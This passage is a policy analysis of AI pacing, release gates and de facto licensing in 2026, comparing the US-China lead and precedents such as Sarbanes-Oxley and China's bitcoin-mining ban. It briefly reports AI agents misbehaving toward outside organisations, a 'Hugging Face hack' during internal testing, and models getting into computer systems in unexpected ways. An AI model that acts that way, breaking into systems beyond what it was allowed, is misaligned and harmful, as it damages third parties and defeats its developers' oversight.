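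Distillation also needs access to a model's outputs, so for most purposes it starts when the model is released. A one-month release gate may postpone the copying by up to a month while American research continues, which would lengthen the research lead slightly. *America First* similarly argues, in discussing pacing, that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. Slowing releases would protect the American lead, but it would do little about the risks of powerful models that companies use only internally. It also wouldn't help if a rival could steal a model before release.

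### China's own rules

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China has had rules for recommendation algorithms since 2021 and for generative AI since 2023, and that public-facing services need a security assessment and a government filing before they launch. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. American opponents of regulation often assume that China's developers face no such rules.

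If Chinese developers spend a month on their country's review process, today's seven-month American lead in released models already includes that month. A similar American review would remove an advantage that American companies now have, but it wouldn't burden them alone. The Chinese process is partly meant to control content, though, and it applies to services offered to the public. It doesn't limit how much compute a lab may use for research, so it's weak evidence that China would match an American capability limit.

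Beijing has also been willing to give up some compute. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged its labs from buying them because it wanted the labs to buy Chinese chips, even though those were worse. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as the clearest sign that China isn't putting a sprint toward artificial general intelligence above everything else. China could equally be preparing for a longer race, in which having its own chip industry would matter more than a few months of progress.

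### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it, for example by capping research compute, without losing its lead. He concludes that it probably can, because its real advantage is its lead in compute, which he thinks is worth several years, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

His argument starts with accidents such as failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might slow overall progress only a little, or not at all. The time saved could plausibly offset a limit that causes a delay of a month or two. It's much harder to believe that it would offset a six-month delay, unless accidents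 get a lot worse.

Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models behind it. The leading labs aren't on track to secure their models against a foreign government, and a theft could erase most or all of the lead at once. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security. Suppose a two-month delay were long enough to prevent a theft that would otherwise erase the whole seven-month lead. Counting only months of lead, the delay would save more than it gives up if the chance of that theft were above 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%, which is high but not absurd.

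Then comes the compute. As AI gets better at research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate, but research is hard to split into parallel tasks, so he puts the gain at about 1.9 times the speed when both labs have equally capable models. These figures fit a square root:

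research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

If research speed grows with the square root of compute, an American lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute would work about 1.9 times as fast. It could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests that the United States could set its research spending at twice China's. By the same rule, its developers would work about 1.4 times as fast as China's and gain roughly five months of lead each year.

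Compute is also useful outside research. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them, in the economy and in the military. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units to China's 0.5), or 15 times as much if three American labs each matched it separately. Parrack thinks this would allow several AI defenders for each Chinese AI attacker. This advantage is reassuring for economic output but less so for security, because defenders have to cover every weakness and an attacker needs to find only one.

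The weakest part of the argument is the conversion from compute to speed. If American labs were doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by almost 11 months a year. Since 2023 it has instead varied between four and 14 months. Perhaps the conversion is only now becoming accurate, as AI takes over more of the research. Or perhaps following is much easier than leading, because a follower knows which ideas work and can copy some of them. In that case the American speed advantage might appear only once China had caught up and had nothing left to copy, which is what "equal capability" implies. The advantage would then be of some help to American labs after they lost their lead, but it wouldn't prevent the loss.

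One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts something similar, with China building clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one lab comes close to parity with the Americans. Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 compares one American lab with one Chinese lab. If three equal Chinese labs combined their chips, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, and the American advantage in research speed to about 8%. The United States would still have far more compute in total and could run many more copies of its models, so pooling weakens the argument about speed much more than the argument about the number of copies. China would also have to persuade competing companies to share their chips, though its government has more power to require this than Washington does.

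Another objection is that export controls might fail while America is going slowly. This is the most serious of the three, because the rest of the argument depends on the compute ratio.

Nanos and colleagues' figure of 1.5 gigawatts shows how leaky the controls have been. A government could also choose to end them. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a government that might enforce its controls on chips and compute strictly or bargain with China over them, and expects a path between the two. In Strange Loop Canon's summary of Alexander's argument, export policy could change the American advantage in compute from 30 times to 1.7 times. By the square-root rule, American research would then be 1.3 times as fast, instead of more than five times as fast. A country that plans to rely on its lead in chips while it slows down therefore has to keep control of the chips first.

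The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that believes it is 14 months ahead might think a six-month pause is safe. If the lead is actually four months and the pause doesn't slow China, the United States ends up two months behind. A limit that officials can adjust as new measurements come in is safer than a fixed pause, and a country with more compute has a better chance of recovering from a mistake. If American developers could work 1.9 times as fast, they would make up the two months in a little over two months. But that assumes the government notices in time and a brief Chinese lead does no lasting harm.

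### Six weeks of pretraining, three days of delay

In November 2026, Anthropic gave a small example of voluntary pacing. Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay precautionary and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that he presented the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown.

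The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, at most a fourteenth of its length, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, without stopping its other research. Its researchers can keep testing new methods and improving existing models, perhaps with chips the new model would have used. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned in the meantime, so the company recovers most of the lost time. LessWrong commenter Roger Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. That could slow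 the company more than the postponed training run, but the estimate of two to three days covers only the run.

A delay has more effect when it slows the research itself. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

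Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait because the wait applies to every new AI model, which also delays that model's help in building the next one. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

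A limit on research compute would slow AI development much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. In the paper's illustration of a company's current compute use, capability research takes 64%, so the cap would cut the compute for that research by more than three-quarters. All of these numbers come from forecasts or models by the AI Futures Project, which wants a slowdown. They are more useful for comparing policies than as predictions.

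If American developers lost a year, a seven-month lead would survive only if Chinese developers lost more than five months. That is a much harder test than Anthropic's six weeks, which Lifland estimates led to a loss of less than a tenth of a month.

### One company's restraint and a law for all

When a law slows every American developer equally, no company falls behind its domestic rivals, but the country can lose more of its lead over China than if only one company slowed down. Suppose company A is seven months ahead of China, and company B, another American company, is six months ahead. If A alone loses six weeks of progress, it ends up five and a half months ahead of China and two weeks behind B, and the national lead falls to B's six months. If a law delays both companies by six weeks, A stays one month ahead of B, but the national lead falls to five and a half months.

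A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a domestic rival, but its country loses little because the rival takes over. The world also gains little safety, because the rival reaches the dangerous capability soon after the first company would have. A law slows every company it covers, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival by complying. But the country can then lose ground to other countries, and that problem is harder to solve.

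*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that employees signed in July, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours a law that would slow development but rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Both are willing to give up some of the lead, but they disagree about how much to give up before another country joins in.

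### Leaders, followers and large markets

The lead equation gives different results for different countries. The United States is months ahead, and because others copy its models, slowing its own development can also slow theirs a little. It also has the most revenue and influence to lose. A limit that sets it back three months probably leaves it in front, but one that sets it back a year may not.

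For a close follower such as China, the second term in the equation is nearly zero. American developers presumably learn something from Chinese open-weight models, but they don't depend on them, so if China alone paused for six months, it would fall from seven months behind to about thirteen. The pause would also do little to postpone the most dangerous capabilities, which tend to appear first in American models. China would do more for safety by limiting open-weight releases. It might lose foreign customers, but it needn't slow its research.

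Europe has a large market but few frontier developers, so a European cap on training would mainly affect Mistral and a handful of others. Because it would move or prevent very little of the world's frontier training, it would do very little for safety, and it would make a European frontier industry even harder to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Europe's small number of frontier companies as a warning against over-regulation, though they also blame a shortage of venture capital.

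Europe stands to lose access to frontier models. If foreign developers withdraw rather than meet its conditions, European companies will work with older models than their competitors. Washington's order in June showed that Europeans can also lose access through a decision they had no part in. A disclosure duty close to California's puts little of this access at risk.

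## Testing and licensing: when a duty to test becomes a power to block

A duty to test a model before release can cost a developer the price of the test or the whole value of the model, depending on what must happen after the test. The developer may have to publish the results or notify the government, which are disclosure duties; wait a fixed time, which is a release gate; or wait for an official's approval, which is a licence to release.

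### Four versions of the same test

Under a rule to test and publish, the developer can release its model the same day it posts the test results. SB 53 comes close to this. The developer pays for testing and paperwork but loses no time, and hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the report is accurate.

Under a test-and-notify rule, officials get the results before release, and perhaps access to the model. They can read details that a public report would leave out and rerun the tests, so a false result is easier to catch. The developer still decides when to release, but the notice gives the government time to use any other power it has over the company, such as export controls.

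A fixed wait costs much more. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait would cost the developer with $30 billion in revenue about $490 million in sales and shorten the lead in released models by a month. Officials can enforce the wait by comparing two dates. The developer knows when the wait will end, so it can book advertising and promise customers a release date.

With a wait for approval, the developer doesn't know when the wait will end or whether the answer will be yes. Suppose officials take a month over each model and refuse one in ten. An approved model loses the developer $500 million in sales, while a refused one loses it the $6 billion that the model would have earned in its first year:

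average cost = 0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × $6 billion = $1.05 billion

More than half of that comes from refusals, even though nine models in ten pass. A one-in-eleven chance of refusal is enough to double the cost of the month's wait. The test itself could be the same in all four versions.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a power to refuse also lets the government extract concessions from a developer whose model needs only government approval to start earning revenue. The think tank worries that these concessions could begin with safety and end with restrictions on speech. A bigger concern for leakage is that developers will adapt in advance. If officials refuse every model above a certain level of hacking ability, developers will learn where that level is and stop building such models for sale, so the licence will work as a capability limit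 even though no law sets one.

### The June order and the first reviews

The United States moved through several of these versions in 2026 without passing a federal law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

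According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft allowed a wait of up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. For the developer in the example, 90 days represents about $1.5 billion in sales and 14 days about $230 million. The 30 days in the final order end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that.

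Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so on paper the order creates a voluntary version of test and notify. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order nevertheless lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because the government would have its own measure of when a model had become dangerous.

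Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied. The department dropped the controls on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. By then Fable 5 had been off the market for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A few approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

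While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to customers that the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model did not reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own tests. The model had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but no working attack. The government therefore held back a model that OpenAI's safety framework would have allowed it to release.

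The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Google also gave the government early access to a model that month, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This apparently caused no delay.

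| Model | What the government did | Effect on public access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Imposed export controls after release | Offline for 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a preview limited to cleared customers | 13 days late |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before release | No reported delay |

The review may not explain all 13 days, because OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people before the full launch. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had intended to open the model to everyone on June 26.

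If the new model brought in $6 billion a year, as in the example, 18 days offline would cost about $300 million and 13 days about $210 million. These sums are large but small compared with the cost of abandoning a data centre, and there is no sign that any developer moved its training or headquarters because of the reviews. But three cases from one summer can't show what companies would do under a permanent rule. A company might accept a delay it expects to be temporary, as OpenAI did when it announced the preview and added that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

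### From Gold Eagle to the auditors

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, which also came out of the June order. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies' models look for flaws, software companies write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. Gold Eagle doesn't review models or delay their release, but it could make a delay more useful. If a new model can break into hospital software, a 30-day wait does little good unless somebody fixes the software in that time. Mayer Brown notes that the announcement left out which developers would take part and whether anyone had promised to install the patches.

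In early August, the administration finished the framework for reviewing models and declined to publish it. People who described it to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The review is voluntary, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News.

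The exclusion of open models matters most for leakage. The framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers don't care about that. An American customer waiting for GPT-5.6 can download a Chinese model immediately. The review therefore delays closed models, which their developers can still switch off, but not open ones, which nobody can recall. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering adding open models. The administration could plausibly stop American cloud companies from hosting unreviewed ones, but it couldn't do much about copies that people abroad already have.

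In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, with four points centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies again on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

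The companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The pledges are also voluntary, and the accord gives no official the power to block a model. However, the accord is broader than the August framework in one respect, because it addresses behavior that can occur long before a release. Its controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

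### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers, who has seen the framework and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

Conner had set out his reasons in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the president now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do. His main evidence is that OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market,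 and he thinks every developer took the export controls as a threat. Still, he wants Congress to create a temporary power to block models, with published reasons and a right to go to court.

The White House rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in its *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release. OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary. But several people on the right, or formerly in the administration, agree with Conner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the system in almost the same words. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI, calls it "informal" licensing with no consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was involuntary preapproval from the start.

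The dispute would be settled if a developer released a covered model after the government had asked it not to. If nothing happened to the company, the White House would be right. No developer is known to have tried since June, which could mean that they all believed the threat or that they found the requests reasonable. Conner seems right about the two weeks in which OpenAI waited. His case for calling the arrangement a standing system is weaker, because Google's release apparently went ahead on time, and because a developer that hears nothing from the government may still release its model, which it couldn't do under the MONITOR Act.

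An informal power to block might burden developers more than a formal one, because they can't plan around criteria they haven't seen. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A court or a new president could therefore end this power quickly, so a company choosing where to build a data centre that will last for decades has little reason to give it much weight.

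### China's review and the ERNIE Bot delay

China has required a security assessment before public launch since 2023. The best-known case is ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, which reportedly reached the public about six months late. That figure matches the gap between March 16, 2023, when Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot, and August 31, when it opened the chatbot to everyone five and a half months later.

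Baidu spent most of the 168 days waiting for rules to exist rather than under review. When it unveiled ERNIE Bot, China had no specific rules for generative AI. Regulators published a draft in April and a final version in July, which took effect on August 15, and Baidu launched 16 days later. Baidu also let invited users and businesses try the chatbot in the meantime, and it might have wanted some months to improve the product anyway. OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem in June 2026, when it held back GPT-5.6 partly because the White House hadn't finished its framework.

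The Chinese process is now routine. More than 700 models had gone through it by the end of 2025, an average of about 25 a month since ERNIE Bot's launch. That rate doesn't show how long each model waited, but a delay from before the system existed is a poor guide to those waits. The process has sped up, but the government's power hasn't weakened. The James Madison Institute describes that power as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say.

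China's review also drives away fewer customers than an American one would. ChatGPT wasn't officially available in mainland China in 2023, so people waiting for ERNIE Bot couldn't easily switch to it, whereas Americans waiting for an American model can switch to a Chinese one. China's review covers only public services, so Baidu's engineers could keep training new versions throughout the 168 days.

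### What happens inside the company during the wait

American release reviews likewise leave developers free to continue research. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned in June that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. The point about sales is strong, given how quickly Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 after Anthropic withdrew its models. The point about development is weaker, because OpenAI's researchers could use GPT-5.6 while the public waited. In the worked example, 13 days of lost sales come to 0.7% of annual revenue, which is too little to slow research much. Repeated refusals would slow it more, because the developer would lose the money that pays for its next model.

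This freedom is a serious safety gap. A rule that applies at release does not prevent accidents in a developer's own tests, such as OpenAI's Hugging Face hack and the three similar incidents that Anthropic later confirmed.

Release gates might even widen the gap. If a company must wait for government approval to sell a powerful model, it may keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Outside researchers then couldn't test the powerful model, and the public would know less about what AI can do.

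How likely a licensing rule is to make developers withhold models depends on its terms. A 30-day wait should postpone releases without cancelling many, because a developer that would earn $6 billion in a year from a model won't give that up to avoid losing $490 million. But if officials refused half of all models, some developers wouldn't apply, especially if applying meant revealing their methods. Companies such as Anthropic already hold back some models for their own reasons, and nobody has measured how many more they would hold back under a licensing rule.

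The usual reply is that governments can review internal models too. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into the models that companies use internally. The June order already lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so a review needn't wait until the product is ready. If a statute required review at the end of training or at first internal use, a company could no longer avoid it by not releasing the model.

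But this has little downside only if the company can keep using the model while officials examine it. If researchers also have to wait, as in the 60-day rule that Gould and Bostock modelled, the country starts to lose its research lead. The release gate then becomes a form of pacing, and a country that adopts it alone faces the same risks as with any other capability limit.

A country could avoid most of that loss by requiring notice and inspection for internal models and a fixed wait only before release. The developer would lose a month of sales but no research time, and it couldn't escape scrutiny by cancelling the release. This would be harder to enforce than a rule that covers only releases, because officials would need people inside the company to find out when it had started using a new model.

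## What disclosure rules and hard limits did in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and no country has capped training compute, so nobody has measured a leakage rate for any frontier AI rule. Other industries have had strict and mild rules for decades, and economists have studied where production moved. None of these industries is much like AI, but they offer a rough test of whether stricter rules push more activity abroad.

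### Sarbanes-Oxley and the New York stock exchanges

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Like SB 53, it mainly requires companies to disclose accurate information about themselves, but it is much stricter. Section 404 makes managers vouch for the internal controls behind their accounts, and executives face legal liability if those controls fail. Much of the Act applies to any company that lists shares on an American exchange, so a German company could avoid those parts by not listing in New York.

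*Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2007) found that the three main New York exchanges had about 30% of the world's foreign listings in both 1998 and 2005, with 894 in the first year and 884 in the second. By 2006 the financial press had largely concluded that foreign companies were choosing London instead, but foreign listings on London's Main Market fell from 466 to 334 between 1998 and 2005. London gained overall only because of its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which had 220 foreign listings by 2005, mostly small companies that would not have listed in New York anyway.

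Sarbanes-Oxley could have kept companies away from New York even though the number listed there held steady. To check, Doidge and colleagues looked at which kinds of company listed there between 1990 and 2001 and predicted how many should have been listed afterwards. They found no shortfall. When they based the prediction on 1997 to 2001 alone, New York fell short in 2004 and 2005, but London, which didn't have Sarbanes-Oxley, fell short by more.

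They were answering several studies that blamed the Act. Kate Litvak had found that the share prices of foreign companies listed in America fell on news that the Act would apply to them in full. That is decent evidence that investors expected compliance to be expensive, but a company can pay for compliance without leaving. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan found that small foreign companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over AIM, while large companies' choices changed little. This is what one would expect if the cost of compliance is mostly fixed.

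A bigger problem with the New York count is that it was stable up to 2005 partly because companies already listed there could hardly leave. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2010) explain in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* that deregistering from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was extremely difficult until March 2007, when the SEC relaxed its conditions. Departures then jumped. More than half of the 144 they studied between 2002 and 2008 came in 2007 or later, according to NBER's summary of the paper.

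Even so, compliance costs don't seem to have been the main reason for leaving. The companies that left were growing slowly and no longer needed outside money. Doidge and colleagues report that when the SEC made leaving easier, share prices reacted worse at companies where insiders were likely to take advantage of outside shareholders than at companies with heavy Sarbanes-Oxley costs. Investors apparently cared more about losing the protection of American law than about saving on compliance.

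The benefits of a New York listing are also the main reason for caution in applying this evidence to AI. In every year from 1990 to 2005, foreign companies listed in New York were worth more than similar companies that weren't, while a London listing brought no such premium. Part of the benefit of listing in New York was that its strict regulator made investors trust the company. A developer that files a risk summary with California gets much less in return, unless its customers start paying extra for well-supervised models. But its costs are also much lower, so it doesn't need much in return.

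### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a compute cap because it restricted computing itself. Bitcoin miners run machines that rapidly guess numbers, and about every ten minutes the network pays a fixed prize to whoever guesses right. Researchers measure the total guessing speed, or hashrate, in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

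China had about three-quarters of the world's hashrate in September 2019. Its share was already falling sharply before the ban, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. Then, in June 2021, the government ordered miners to stop. The world's hashrate dropped 38% that month, roughly China's remaining share, so Chinese miners seem to have switched off more or less together. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, shows who gained between the end of April and the end of August:

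| Country | Share in April 2021 | Share in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% |

Some of this is arithmetic, since every other country's share rises when the biggest mining country drops out. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. The world total fell to a low of 57 on June 27. By December 21 it was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, and by February it had set a record of 248. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), an update to the university's map of where mining happens.

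So the world total recovered in less than six months. The leakage rate depends on what would have happened without the ban. Suppose the total before the ban was 190, of which China had 38%, or 72. In December the total was about 190 again, and China's reported share was around 21%, or 40. If nothing would have changed without the ban, China lost 32 and the rest of the world gained 32, so the leakage rate is 100%. But if the total would have grown to 210 with China keeping its share, China lost 40 and the rest of the world gained only 20 because of the ban, so the rate is 50%. Both rates are far above any that economists have measured for pollution rules.

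The 40 is surprising for a country with a complete ban. Reported mining in China went from zero in August to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could build that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had probably never stopped and had used virtual private networks to appear to be elsewhere. This would also explain why Germany and Ireland had noticeable shares of the world's mining but no known large mines. It also means some of the mining that appeared to leave China that summer stayed there.

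Five years later the ban still hasn't worked. China was back in third place with a 14% share in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts its share at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or 115 exahashes per second. That is more than the 72 in the example, so illegal Chinese miners may now be making more guesses than legal ones did just before the ban, though with much better machines. These newer shares come from Luxor, a mining company that combines data from mining pools, machine sales and software, so they aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

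The ban probably failed abroad too. Beijing imposed it partly to save energy, but the Cambridge update cites research suggesting that moving the machines worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint. Countries that attract the work may also end up regulating it. Kazakhstan had power cuts within months, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, and by 2026 it had dropped out of the top ten.

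Bitcoin mining is close to a worst case for leakage, mostly because the total reward is fixed. When 38% of the machines stopped, the same number of coins went to the other 62%, so each remaining machine could expect to earn about 61% more (1 ÷ 0.62) until new ones joined. An American cap on training would send some customers to Chinese developers, but it wouldn't automatically raise those developers' income by that much. Mining is also easy to split among small sites, which are easy to hide. Ten sheds of 100 machines earn about as much in total as one shed of 1,000. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, plus staff who know how to run it.

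However, AI developers can use some of the same sites as cryptocurrency miners. Philpot reports that publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, which suggests that a site with power and a grid connection can switch from mining to AI. The chips and expertise are harder to replace.

### Stem cells and the limits of a funding rule

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from existing lines. A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and scientists had to destroy an embryo to start a new one. Most of the existing lines were of little use for treating patients because they had grown on mouse cells and were contaminated. The rule applied only to federal grants, so anyone with private or state money could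 still create new lines if they kept the work physically separate from federally funded work.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 of the founding papers in stem cell research. For comparison, it did the same for RNA interference, a method for silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields around 1998, but the government restricted only stem cell research. Relative to RNA interference, American stem cell output was 59% below the rest of the world's in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below in 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

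Most of the recovery came from scientists with other sources of funding. Researchers at the top 25 American universities caught up almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004. By 2006 it had about $50 million in donor support, twice what the federal government spent on the whole field in 2005. The number of papers by Americans alone fell the most, while the number with both American and foreign authors dipped in 2001 and then held up.

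*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) covered a longer period and found no significant loss overall. Between 1999 and 2010, Americans wrote or co-wrote 34% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. That fits with the recovery found in the earlier study, though a twelve-year share can easily hide two bad years. Within the United States, the work moved to states that funded it, above all California, which accounted for 30% of American papers.

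Some of the work probably did go abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of work on creating new lines, which the rule targeted, fell while countries with looser rules put extra effort into it. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. But neither group calculated a leakage rate. The 59% is a gap between Americans and everyone else, and it would be the same whether Americans had published less or foreigners had published more, so it is better evidence of a temporary loss of relative position than of leakage.

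The most useful comparison in this literature is between countries that constrained embryonic stem cell research to different degrees. In ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, laws or strong cultural objections held the research back, and in most cases the restrictions went further than limiting grants. These countries produced 25% of the world's papers on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells, but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. The United States, which restricted only funding, kept its share. The science was equally mobile in both groups, so the difference looks like a result of how severe the restrictions were. It might also reflect public opinion, since a country that forbids embryo research probably has fewer scientists who want to do it.

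When the US government limited federal funding for stem cell research, American researchers could legally continue in the same city with money from other sources. AI developers couldn't get around a cap on training this way, because it would apply whoever was paying. A limit on federal funding would barely affect frontier AI developers, since they hardly depend on federal grants.

### Clean air and carbon prices

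A company that faces the Clean Air Act or a carbon price can keep its factory running if it pays for cleaner equipment or permits, so both rules fall somewhere between a disclosure duty and a ban. For a long time, economists struggled to find any link between strict pollution rules and where multinationals built their factories. Ederington, Levinson and Minier suggested in 2005 that this may be because the industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move.

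After Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, counties with dirty air faced much stricter rules than counties with clean air, so two companies in the same industry could face different rules depending on where their plants were. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) compares such companies using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. It finds that the Act caused the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

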